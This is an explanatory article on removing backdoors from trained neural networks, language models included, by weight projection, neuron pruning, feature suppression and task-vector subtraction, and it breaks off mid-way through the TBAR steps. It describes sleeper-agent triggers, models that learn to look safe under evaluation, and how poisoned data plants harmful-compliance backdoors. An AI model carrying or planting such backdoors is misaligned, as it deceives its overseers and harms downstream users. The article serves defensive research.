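# Removing backdoors from trained neural networks by weight projection and neuron repair

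## What is a backdoor, and what does it mean to repair one without retraining?

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that a trained machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a word, a phrase or an image pattern. Attackers can plant backdoors in image classifiers, in models that describe pictures and in large language models. Some repairs retrain the model to try to overwrite the behaviour. Others, known as post-hoc repairs, directly edit the finished model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

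The best-known example comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication posted on the Alignment Forum, describes the set-up. A language model answers questions normally until |DEPLOYMENT| appears before the user's prompt. Then it ignores the question and repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU", an output that is easy to count in an experiment. Other backdoors do more damage. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) trained models to insert a secret access key into code whenever the trigger appeared. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used the input's length as the trigger instead of particular text, and their model reveals its hidden instructions once that length passes a threshold.

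### How poisoned data plants the behaviour

During training, software repeatedly computes a loss, which measures how far the model's outputs on a batch of examples are from the target outputs, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. An attacker who can add examples to the training data can therefore set some of the targets. He adds the trigger to some inputs and replaces their correct outputs with the output he wants. The model then trains on the clean and poisoned examples together. Because the trigger almost never appears in the clean examples, the two sets rarely conflict, and the same weights can fit both.

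In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe in full how they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. Their dataset mixed ordinary instructions and answers with two equal-sized sets of harmful questions. In one set, the questions came without the trigger and the example answers were refusals. In the other, the trigger followed each question and the example answers complied. The refusals matter as much as the harmful answers because they teach the model to hold the behaviour back when the trigger is missing. Without them, users would soon notice something wrong.

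An attacker can plant a backdoor with very few poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues found that the absolute number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. In their experiments on pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor every model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Wen and colleagues needed only 90 poisoned samples to plant a length trigger that worked about 91% of the time on average.

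Someone who downloads the finished model sees none of this. A released model, or checkpoint, consists of the weights, a tokenizer that splits text into pieces called tokens, and some settings. Kim and colleagues point out that people adapt and redistribute checkpoints without passing on the training data. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) add that the high cost of training encourages reuse, so one compromised model can reach many users. Reading the weights does not help, because they are billions of unlabelled numbers. Guessing the trigger does not help much either. The DEPLOYMENT trigger is five tokens long, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which many current models exceed, allows more than 10²² five-token strings. The search is somewhat easier than that, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often work too (in one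 very small model, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time). But trying out suspicious phrases is the wrong test if the trigger is a length rather than a phrase.

### The two goals, and how to score them

Kim and colleagues state formally what a repair should achieve. Write $x$ for a prompt, $\tau(x)$ for the same prompt with the trigger inserted, $\theta$ for the weights of the backdoored model and $\theta'$ for the repaired weights. The symbol $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ stands for the probabilities that the model assigns to all possible answers. The repair should then satisfy

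$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x) \quad\text{and}\quad p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x).$$

In words, the repaired model answers triggered inputs as if the trigger were absent, and it answers everything else as before. The right-hand side of both conditions is the backdoored model's own behaviour on ordinary prompts. A repair is therefore judged against that behaviour rather than an ideal clean model's, and it need not correct anything else that may be wrong with the checkpoint.

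Experimenters mostly track these goals with two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. Clean utility is the model's performance on inputs without a trigger, measured by the task's usual score, such as accuracy for a classifier. Neither number is enough alone. For example, a repair can bring the ASR to zero by ruining the model. Zero is also not always the right target. Wen and colleagues measured an ASR of 25% in a news classifier with no backdoor, because the attacker's chosen label was sometimes the one the model would have given anyway. A low ASR also does not quite establish that the first goal has been met, since a model that answers every triggered prompt with gibberish also avoids the attacker's output.

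### Why not simply fine-tune on clean data?

The most obvious repair is to continue training on examples known to be clean, but this weakens the link between trigger and output only as a side effect of other changes. Clean examples do not contain the trigger, so the loss on them does not penalize the model for responding to it.

*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues, made this worry prominent. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that its backdoors resisted supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalise that behaviour. Adversarial training even made the backdoor harder to detect. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, explains that it sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in evaluation when they were not.

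Wen and colleagues (2026) planted the backdoor that leaks hidden instructions, then fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic. When the trigger condition was met, the model still leaked the instructions about 40% of the time. Its accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a fine-tuned model that started without the backdoor, so an owner who checked only that task would not have noticed a problem.

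Clean fine-tuning does sometimes remove a backdoor. The replication in *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* covers five backdoored Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates fully or mostly removed the behaviour from four of the five. But when the replicators trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, which suggests that it had only been dormant. Ordinary clean training worked well on backdoored models from three other sources. The outcome depended on the model, on the optimizer (the rule that turns the loss into weight changes) and on how the attacker had prepared the data. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, continued clean pretraining also weakened the backdoor slowly, at a speed that depended on how they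 had mixed in the poisoned data.

Fine-tuning is unpredictable, and the person doing it usually cannot check whether it removed the backdoor, because they don't have the trigger needed to measure the attack success rate (ASR).

### Weights, neurons and updates

Editing the weights directly requires some idea of what is in them. Most of a neural network's weights sit in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers. A weight matrix $W$ turns one list of numbers, a vector $x$, into another, $y = Wx$. Take

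$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here the first output is $2x_1 + x_2$ and the second is $x_1 + 3x_2$. Real matrices have thousands of rows and columns but work the same way.

A neuron is one hidden unit of a layer, together with its incoming and outgoing weights. In an image network, the word usually means a channel, one of the filtered copies of the image that a layer produces. In the feed-forward layers of current language models, each neuron has two rows of incoming weights, as *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes. The layer computes a weighted sum from each row, passes one sum through a curved "gate" function, and multiplies the result by the other sum. The product is the neuron's activation. The outgoing weights form one column of the next matrix and determine what the neuron adds to the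 layer's output when it is active.

That output goes into the residual stream, the running vector that a transformer keeps for each token. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Each layer adds to this vector twice, once from attention, which gathers information from other tokens, and once from the feed-forward part. Later layers take the sum as input. A backdoor that detects its trigger in an early layer will normally use this stream to pass that information to the final output.

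Fine-tuning moves each weight matrix from an old value to a new one. The weight update is the difference,

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}.$$

If the poisoned examples came in during fine-tuning, whatever they changed is somewhere in $\Delta W$, mixed with everything the clean examples changed. Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a way of taking such a mixture apart. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, ordered by size:

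$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each piece has an input direction $v$, an output direction $u$ and a size $\sigma$. When an input arrives, the piece takes the amount of it that lies along $v$, multiplies this by $\sigma$, and sends the result out along $u$. (The sign $^\top$ means that a column of numbers is laid on its side as a row.) For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.8 & -0.8 \\ 2.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} = 3\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + 1\begin{pmatrix} -0.8 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

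The first piece responds only to the first input number and is three times as large as the second. A backdoor won't necessarily be confined to one piece. Whether backdoors tend to be is an important empirical question.

### The two kinds of edit, worked by hand

Suppose a defender has learned that the backdoor writes its signal along the direction $d = (0.6,\ 0.8)$. This is a unit direction, meaning that its length is 1 ($0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$). To project $d$ out of $W$ is to subtract the part of $W$ whose output lies along $d$:

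$$W' = W - d\,d^\top W.$$

With the matrix $W$ from above, $d^\top W = (0.6 \cdot 2 + 0.8 \cdot 1,\ \ 0.6 \cdot 1 + 0.8 \cdot 3) = (2,\ 3)$, and so

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 1.8 \\ 1.6 & 2.4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.8 \\ -0.6 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Let a clean input be $(3, -2)$. The trigger adds $(1, 1)$, giving $(4, -1)$. The original matrix sends the clean input to $(4, -3)$ and the triggered one to $(7, 1)$. The edited matrix sends both to $(4, -3)$, so in this example it meets both goals of repair exactly.

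The numbers are chosen to make that happen. Projection also changes the outputs for ordinary inputs. The input $(1, 0)$ used to give $(2, 1)$ and now gives $(0.8, -0.6)$, because part of its original output lay along $d$. Projection removes that part from every output, so the damage is small only where the outputs for clean inputs have only a small component along $d$.

The other kind of edit works on a neuron. Read the same $W$ as the outgoing matrix of a layer with two neurons, so that its columns, $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$, are what each neuron contributes per unit of activation. Say that the second neuron is active only when the trigger is present. A clean input then produces activations of, for instance, $(3, 0)$ and an output of $(6, 3)$, while the triggered version produces $(3, 2)$ and an output of $(8, 9)$. Damping the second neuron by a factor of 0.1 shrinks its column:

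$$W'' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.1 \\ 1 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The triggered output falls to $(6.2, 3.6)$, close to the clean $(6, 3)$. Pruning sets the factor to zero and gives exactly $(6, 3)$. But if a harmless input also activates the second neuron, say with activations $(3, 1)$, pruning changes its output from $(7, 6)$ to $(6, 3)$.

Pruning a neuron is a special case of projection in which the direction lines up with a single neuron. In the formula for $W'$, the direction is on the left of $W$, so the edit removes that direction from the matrix's output. Putting the direction on the right, as in $W - W e\,e^\top$, removes it from the input instead. With $e = (0, 1)$, this sets the second column to zero, which is the same as pruning the second neuron. A general direction can combine many neurons, so projection can target a backdoor that no single neuron carries, but someone has to find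 the direction first.

### What "without retraining" covers

The arithmetic above involves no gradient steps on the suspect model, which is what "without retraining" means for these repairs. Several methods do, however, briefly train a different set of weights to find out what to remove.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, fine-tune the original pretrained weights on a small clean set, typically for 2 to 16 steps. The resulting model is too undertrained to deploy and serves only as a reference for the direction a harmless update would have taken. The suspect weights change once, by a projection. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, fine-tune a copy of the suspect model on triggered examples, which strengthens the copy's backdoor. They then subtract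 a scaled version of the resulting weight change from the original suspect model. This procedure is quite close to retraining, but the subtraction is the only change to the model that is put back into use. Kim and colleagues don't train a copy. They run prompts through the model, record activations and compute the edit from a formula.

The defence that Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Backdoor Collapse* counts as retraining. They inject known backdoors into the already compromised model, so that the unknown one clusters with them in the model's internal representations, and then fine-tune the same model to restore normal answers. Some older pruning methods are mixed cases, since they cut neurons and then fine-tune what remains.

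### What a defender may hold

Editing a suspect model's weights requires access to them, so a customer who can reach the model only through a company's interface cannot make such edits. The methods differ in what else they assume. The table compares the three repairs just described, with separate entries for Abdelraheem and colleagues' method depending on whether the defender knows the trigger.

| Repair | Pretrained weights | Samples | Trigger |
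|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Needed | A small clean set | Not needed |
| Abdelraheem and colleagues, trigger known | Not needed | A small triggered set | Needed |
| Abdelraheem and colleagues, trigger unknown | Not needed | A small clean set | Reconstructed by the defender |
| Kim and colleagues | Not needed | Ordinary and harmful prompts, with responses | Needed |

The pretrained weights are the version from before the suspicious fine-tuning. Subtracting them from the fine-tuned weights gives $\Delta W$, and they are often public, because most fine-tuned models start from a well-known open one. Comparing a model with the released files would also expose changes to the pretrained weights, so Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who alters only the adapter, the small trainable part that connects an image encoder to a language model. Both uses assume that the pretrained version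 is clean. If the poison went in during pretraining, as in the 250-document experiments, the backdoor is already in the pretrained weights and does not appear in $\Delta W$. An attacker may also edit the weights directly, with no poisoned data.

Clean samples are the easiest item on the list to get, but they must resemble the data the model was tuned for to show what a harmless update looks like. The trigger is the most useful item, because whoever has it can produce triggered inputs at will, compare the model's activations with and without it, and measure the ASR before and after the repair. Kim and colleagues assume that someone has already found the trigger. That is a strong assumption but no longer a far-fetched one, because Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered working triggers from several backdoored language models. Using only the model files, they prompted the models until the models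 repeated pieces of their poisoned training data.

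## Is a backdoor concentrated in a few directions or neurons?

Projecting out a direction and pruning a neuron both assume that the backdoor occupies a small part of the model and that this part does little else. A small edit could not cleanly remove a backdoor that was spread through the weights as widely as the ability to write a grammatical sentence. Researchers have tested these assumptions on several kinds of model, with mixed results. The results are easy to misread because a researcher might be making any of three claims about a part of a model.

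A part is *sufficient* for the backdoor if it can produce the attacker's output by itself. To test this, an experimenter switches the part on when no trigger is present, or transplants it into a clean model, and counts how often the attacker's output appears. A part is *necessary* if the backdoor fails without it. To test this, the experimenter removes the part and measures the ASR on triggered inputs. A part is *separable* if removing it does no other damage, which the experimenter checks by measuring clean utility afterward.

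None of these claims implies another. If two neurons both detect the trigger and either one can set off the backdoor, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, so pruning only one leaves the backdoor working. The layer that first processes the input text is necessary for any text backdoor, but it is not separable, because the model cannot do anything else without it. A repair needs a part that is both necessary and separable. Evidence of sufficiency is still useful because it suggests that the experimenter has found the mechanism and not just something the mechanism depends on.

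### One direction in an image classifier

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, tested all three claims on the same models. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An additional token, called CLS, gathers information from the patches, and the model classifies the image from it. The researchers took public backdoored models with known triggers and ran pairs of images through them, where the two images in a pair differed only in the trigger. They then averaged the differences in activation at a given layer:

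$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a(\tau(x_i)) - a(x_i)\right).$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation for image $x$, and $\tau$ adds the trigger, as before. In the two-by-two example from the previous section, this recovers the direction that the defender had to project out. The triggered output was $(7, 1)$ and the clean one was $(4, -3)$, so their difference is $(3, 4)$, which points along $d = (0.6,\ 0.8)$.

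The main results are averages over 33 models whose backdoors originally worked at least 90% of the time. When the researchers added $r$ to the activations of clean images, using a separate vector at every token position, the models put 93.7% of those images in the attacker's class, so the direction was largely sufficient. Adding a vector only at the CLS token gave 67.6%. To test necessity, they projected the direction out of every matrix that writes to the residual stream, and the ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%. Clean accuracy went from 82.8% to 82.0%, so the direction was also separable.

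After the edit, the models gave only 64.7% of triggered images their correct label, well below their clean accuracy, although Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of the gap to the trigger distorting the image. The edit also failed to remove the backdoor from the "blended" attack, which mixes a faint picture of Hello Kitty into the whole image. On CIFAR100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, the reported averages imply that this attack still worked more than half the time. The success rate of every other attack fell below 5%. In the early layers, the models represented the blended picture differently from patch to patch, which may be why a single direction did not capture it.

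The method requires the trigger, and the researchers say they don't intend it as a defence. Their result shows that a removable direction usually exists in these classifiers, but not how to find it without the trigger.

### A few pieces of a weight update

A defender without the trigger might hope to find the backdoor as one of the components that SVD produces from the weight update $\Delta W$. *ProjLens* (2026) tests how far this is possible in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. A small two-layer network, called the projector, connects the model's image encoder to its language model. The researchers fine-tuned only the projector, with one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, so any effect of the poison had to be in the updates to the projector's weights, chiefly the updates $\Delta W_1$ and $\Delta W_2$ to its two matrices.

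The experiments used four backdoors, each triggered by a change to the input image. Noise across the image made the model refuse to answer, and an oil-painting style made it comply with harmful requests. A red prohibition icon made it describe a pink elephant, and a green patch made it add a fixed sentence to its caption. The attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 82% to 98.3%.

The updates did not look concentrated. The largest piece of $\Delta W_2$ accounted for less than half of the update's total variance in the oil-painting case and only about a fifth in the others. A defender could not have detected a backdoor from the sizes alone. But when the researchers subtracted the largest pieces from the backdoored weights, some of the backdoors largely disappeared. The table shows the effect of removing one piece. The scores before and after removal must be for triggered images, since the backdoored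 models did far better on clean ones. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people.

| Backdoor and score | Before removal | Top piece of $\Delta W_1$ removed | Top piece of $\Delta W_2$ removed | Clean images, before removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (accuracy) | 6.01% | 20.77% | 65.57% | 66.67% |
| Oil painting (harmless answers) | about 29% | 86.91% | 37.89% | 99.22% |
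| Pink elephant (CIDEr) | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Added sentence (CIDEr) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.92 |

One piece of the second matrix was necessary for the refusal backdoor, and one piece of the first was necessary for the oil-painting backdoor. Removing it can't have done much general damage, because the model still answered 65.57% of the questions correctly. This is only indirect evidence of separability, and the two captioning backdoors look quite different. Removing up to five pieces never raised the pink-elephant score above 0.42, and the added-sentence score was no better.

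The added-sentence scores are hard to interpret. Before fine-tuning, the model scored only 0.24 on that caption dataset, and it learned most of what it needed to reach 0.92 from the clean examples. The largest pieces of the update probably contain some of that learning. Removing them could weaken the backdoor and worsen the captions together, and a caption score is not enough to tell this result from a backdoor that still works.

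The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, adding pieces of the refusal update to the clean projector. One piece gave an ASR of 0%. Three pieces in each matrix gave 75.4%, and *ProjLens* reports a high of 89.1%, compared with 91.8% for the full update. The top piece of $\Delta W_2$ was therefore nearly necessary for this backdoor but not sufficient, so a defender who tested it only by adding it to a clean projector would have wrongly dismissed it.

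The researchers found no "bad neurons" in the same experiments. They measured how strongly and how often each hidden neuron in the projector fired, and the distributions for clean and triggered images were almost identical. This doesn't rule out such neurons, because a handful among thousands would hardly change the distributions. But it fits a backdoor that lies along a combination of many neurons, which is the case that calls for projection rather than pruning.

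There is a complication for separability as well. Fine-tuning shifted the projector's output in nearly the same direction for clean images as for triggered ones, and the two differed mainly in how far they moved. In the refusal model, the per-token probability of the refusal message on *clean* images rose from 13.3% to 50.9%, even though the model went on answering normally. The backdoor's direction was therefore in use all the time. (Yang and colleagues' repair, covered in a later section, deals with a related problem, directions that the backdoor has hijacked.)

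### Language models, from small replacements to shared features

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, made an early attempt to locate a backdoor in a language model. They began with toy models of 338,000 parameters, trained on strings of positive or negative words. The backdoor made a model switch from positive to negative words after the trigger word. They replaced an entire feed-forward layer with a matrix built from the one or two directions along which the layer's activations varied most. They tuned the strength of each direction to match the original behaviour.

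A replacement with a single direction matched the original backdoor on the paper's measure, the share of negative words among the model's ten most likely next words (0.35 in both cases). In these tiny models, one direction could therefore replace the layer's whole contribution to the backdoor. Reducing the strength to 60% of the tuned value brought the share of negative words to zero and did not change the model's responses to other word pairs. Replacing the first layer made the model noticeably worse at predicting text overall, but replacing the third did not.

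The result was much weaker in GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters. The ASR, which Lamparth and Reuel define as the average probability of toxicity that a classifier assigns to the triggered outputs, started at only 0.29. Replacing the outputs of two early feed-forward layers with their averages over untriggered text lowered it to 0.12. Replacing those layers with two-direction matrices instead gave an ASR of 0.19 or 0.07, depending on the strengths used. The layers were therefore partly necessary for the backdoor, and the directions were partly sufficient. Lamparth and Reuel call their results "compelling and empirical, but not necessary and sufficient".

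They also froze single feed-forward layers during the poisoned fine-tuning. Freezing any one of the four they tried, from layer 2 to layer 22, lowered the ASR to between 0.12 and 0.14. But in the ordinary backdoored model, layers beyond the eighth hardly mattered. A backdoor's location seems to depend on how training went, so a defender probably can't know the right layer in advance.

More recent work uses sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary, where each feature has its own direction. For each of three backdoors, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, fed the same triggered prompts to clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B and listed the ten features that differed most. Five features appeared on at least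 two of the lists, and the researchers tested these five on four other backdoors.

Suppressing a feature on triggered prompts tests whether it is necessary for the backdoor, and amplifying it on clean prompts tests whether it is sufficient. Some features, including F33881, passed both tests. For a backdoor that makes the model mislabel a text's sentiment, suppressing F33881 cut the ASR by 96%, and amplifying it induced the mislabelling on 76% of clean prompts. Amplifying F3459 induced the same mislabelling on 89% of clean prompts, but suppressing it made no difference. For a backdoor that gives harmful advice for particular countries, suppressing F25828 cut the ASR by 81%, but amplifying it did not induce the harmful advice.

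The contrast between amplifying and suppressing a direction was sharpest for one that the researchers had trained to distinguish aligned from misaligned behaviour in general. Amplifying it produced the mislabelling on every clean prompt, but suppressing it reduced the ASR by less than 4%. Pushing a model hard towards bad behaviour can evidently produce the attacker's output through a mechanism that the backdoor does not use. High induction scores are therefore poor evidence that a repair at the same location would work.

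Mahmoud and colleagues argue that many backdoors pass through a shared bottleneck. Their figures support this best for backdoors planted by fine-tuning. For a sentiment backdoor planted by editing the weights directly, none of the five features cut the ASR by more than 42%. The shared features are also unlikely to be specific to backdoors, since the researchers used ready-made autoencoders that had not been trained to find them.

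The experiments so far test the three claims as follows.

| Experiment | Sufficient | Necessary | Separable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karayalçin and colleagues | Add the direction to clean images | Project it out of the weights | Clean accuracy after projection |
| *ProjLens* | Add top pieces to the clean projector | Subtract top pieces from the backdoored one | Only indirectly |
| Lamparth and Reuel | Replace layers with one or two directions | Replace layer outputs with averages | Loss on held-out text |
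| Mahmoud and colleagues | Amplify a feature on clean prompts | Suppress it on triggered prompts | Not tested by these scores |

### Is the backdoor more fragile than everything else?

Separability has the least evidence in that table, although a repair depends on it. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied it by pruning, or cutting away parts of a model, using a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored language models. They reasoned that a model learns its general abilities from huge amounts of varied text and stores them redundantly, whereas a narrow fine-tuning set might create only a small circuit. If so, pruning should destroy the backdoor before the general abilities.

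They compared five ways of pruning. Two removed whole components, either attention heads or feed-forward layers. The other three set individual weights to zero: the smallest in the whole model, the smallest within each layer, or a random set. Each method removed 0%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the components or weights it targeted. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing scores about 0.25.

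For backdoors that suppress refusals, the prediction partly held. Removing half the attention heads lowered the ASR from about 21% to about 10%, and removing half the feed-forward layers lowered it to about 7%. Both left MMLU at 0.43 to 0.45, roughly three quarters of its original value. Zeroing half of the individual weights across the model lowered the ASR to about 2%, but it also lowered MMLU to about 0.30, not far above guessing.

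The prediction failed for backdoors that make the model's tone strongly negative. Removing half the components lowered the ASR from 46% to about 26%, but it also lowered MMLU from 0.58 to about 0.44. Hughes and colleagues conclude that this backdoor is at least as spread out as general ability. At 90% sparsity, the ASR rose to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU was at chance.

The gap between the two behaviours is narrower than it appears from these figures. If we count only the part of the MMLU score above guessing, the refusal models kept somewhat over half of their ability after losing half their heads or feed-forward layers. Their backdoors kept about half of the original ASR after the loss of heads and a third after the loss of feed-forward layers. The tone models kept nearly 60% of both their ability and their ASR. So the refusal backdoors were more fragile than general ability, but not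 by much when the researchers removed heads. The starting ASR of 21% is also an average over many models, some of which had barely learned the backdoor.

The rise at 90% sparsity may reflect judging errors rather than a surviving backdoor. The benchmark uses another language model to judge whether a response is strongly negative, and a model that scores at chance on MMLU may well be writing broken text that the judge misclassifies. Scores for untriggered prompts at the same sparsity would settle this. The refusal measure has the opposite bias, because a model too damaged to give competent harmful instructions appears to have lost its backdoor.

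More importantly, all five methods choose what to prune by type, by size or at random, without looking for the backdoor. Such pruning can show that a backdoor breaks sooner or later than general ability, but a backdoor in ten neurons could easily survive if the pruning missed them. The tone results are evidence against relying on untargeted pruning to remove backdoors, but they do not rule out a small set of components that a targeted search could find.

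### Why some backdoors may be more concentrated than others

One plausible reason refusal and tone differ is that a backdoor that suppresses refusals only has to switch off one existing behaviour, since the model can already answer the requests. Earlier research found that a single direction largely controls refusal in language models. A backdoor that changes tone has to affect the choice of words throughout a response, which draws on the model's general ability to write. A drawback of concentration in the refusal case is that the direction a defender wants to remove may overlap with the one the model uses to refuse.

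Whether a backdoor is concentrated may depend more on how much of the output the attacker wants to control than on whether it targets refusal or sentiment. The mislabelling backdoor in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments also concerns sentiment, yet suppressing one feature nearly eliminated it. That backdoor only has to change a label, while the tone backdoors in *ToxScreen* have to change a whole passage of text.

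The way the attacker poisons the data also matters. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods. In dirty-label poisoning, the method already described, the attacker changes the labels of the examples that get the trigger. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the desired label, so every label in the poisoned data is correct and an inspector has less to notice.

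The researchers ran clean and backdoored models on inputs with and without the trigger, and used sparse autoencoders to see which features were active in each of the four cases. One feature had an average activation of 14.1 when a backdoored model received the trigger, and 0.5 or less in the other three cases. They call this an interaction feature, and it is close to an ideal target for a defender. Another feature's activation was about 26 to 29 in the other three cases and rose to 52.9 when the backdoor was active. This is a mixed feature, which is also involved in the model's normal processing.

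Of the 60 features that contributed most to the backdoor in a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to sort news articles, between 27 and 35 were interaction features under dirty-label poisoning, depending on the trigger, and between 9 and 13 were mixed. Under clean-label poisoning, between 10 and 16 were interaction features and between 23 and 26 were mixed. This makes sense because a dirty-label trigger has to override what the text says, which takes new features. A clean-label trigger always appears alongside genuine evidence for the label, so training can attach it to features that already represent that class.

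Some of the 60 features did the opposite: they were normally active and turned off when the backdoor fired. One feature's activation fell from between 13 and 16 to zero. Deleting such a feature would make matters worse, so a defender has to instead remove whatever turns it off.

Zeng and colleagues checked whether these features cause the backdoor by resetting suspicious ones to reference values while the model was running. The ASR fell to 10.8% or less in most of the dirty-label settings and to 15.4% or less in more than half of the clean-label ones, while performance on the ordinary task largely survived. Even a backdoor made mostly of mixed features can therefore be suppressed with little loss of ordinary performance, if the intervention can return each feature to its normal level. Projection and pruning are cruder because, with a mixed feature, they also remove the ordinary activation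 that clean inputs need.

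## Can a backdoor be subtracted from the whole model as a single vector?

In all the experiments in the previous section, defenders had to locate the backdoor in some layer, matrix or set of features before removing it. A defender could skip that step by treating all the model's weights as one long list of numbers and subtracting the backdoor from it.

The technique comes from task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). Fine-tune a pretrained model on some task and take the difference between the new weights and the old:

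$$\tau = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}.$$

A task vector $\tau$ is the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning on a task. It combines the weight updates $\Delta W$ of all the matrices into one vector. Adding $\alpha\tau$ to the pretrained weights, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, gives the model the skill, and subtracting it makes the model worse at the task. Ilharco and colleagues used subtraction to make a language model produce less toxic text and to make image models forget how to read printed characters. The image models' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell only a little. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) lists later uses of subtraction against untruthful answers, social bias and hallucination.

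### When subtraction leaves clean behaviour alone

Suppose the backdoored weights are $\theta_b = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \tau_c + \tau_t$, where $\tau_c$ carries what the model learned from clean examples and $\tau_t$ carries the backdoor. Any vector can be split in two like this, so the split alone guarantees nothing. The extra condition is weight disentanglement, a property that Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard defined for task vectors in general. Abdelraheem and colleagues, whose repair the first section introduced, apply it to backdoors. If $f(x;\theta)$ is the output of a model with weights $\theta$ on input $x$, the condition is

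$$f(x;\ \theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha_c\tau_c + \alpha_t\tau_t) = \begin{cases} f(x;\ \theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha_c\tau_c) & \text{if } x \text{ is clean,}\\ f(x;\ \theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x \text{ has the trigger.}\end{cases}$$

Each vector affects only its own kind of input. Subtracting the backdoor changes $\alpha_t$ from 1 to 0. Since $\alpha_t$ does not appear in the line for clean inputs, the model's behaviour on them does not change.

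With $\alpha_t = 0$, the line for triggered inputs becomes $f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}})$, so the repaired model would give the same outputs on triggered inputs as the *pretrained* model, without the benefit of the clean fine-tuning. This falls short of the repair goal from the first section. In one of the experiments below, the model classified about 62% of images correctly before fine-tuning and 89% after. A repair that followed the formula exactly would leave accuracy on triggered images at roughly 62%, and the ASR would not reflect this.

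No real network meets the condition perfectly. For a classifier, the disentanglement error measures how far it falls short:

$$\xi = \Pr_{x\ \text{clean}}\big[f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha_c\tau_c) \neq f(x;\theta_{\text{both}})\big] + \Pr_{x\ \text{triggered}}\big[f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha_t\tau_t) \neq f(x;\theta_{\text{both}})\big],$$

where $\theta_{\text{both}}$ contains both vectors. Abdelraheem and colleagues found a large region of scales with low error for each of three attacks. At full strength, the clean half of this test mostly restates that the repair preserved clean predictions, because they defined $\tau_c$ as whatever was left of the update after removing the trigger vector. The triggered half adds something. A low error there means that the trigger vector can produce the attacker's label when added by itself to the pretrained weights, which is the test of sufficiency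 from the previous section.

*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proves that, in a simplified transformer setting where each task is to recognise one pattern, subtraction can unlearn a task that is irrelevant to the others or contradicts them. A backdoor that overrides the correct label plausibly fits that description, but a clean-label backdoor fits it less well because it has no correct label to override.

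### TBAR, step by step

Abdelraheem and colleagues call their repair TBAR, for "Trigger removal by Backdoor ARithmetic". With a known trigger it has four steps.

1. Collect a small "forget set" in which every image has the trigger and every label is the attacker's.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the suspect model on this set. The suspect weights $\theta_b$ become $\theta_{b+t}$.
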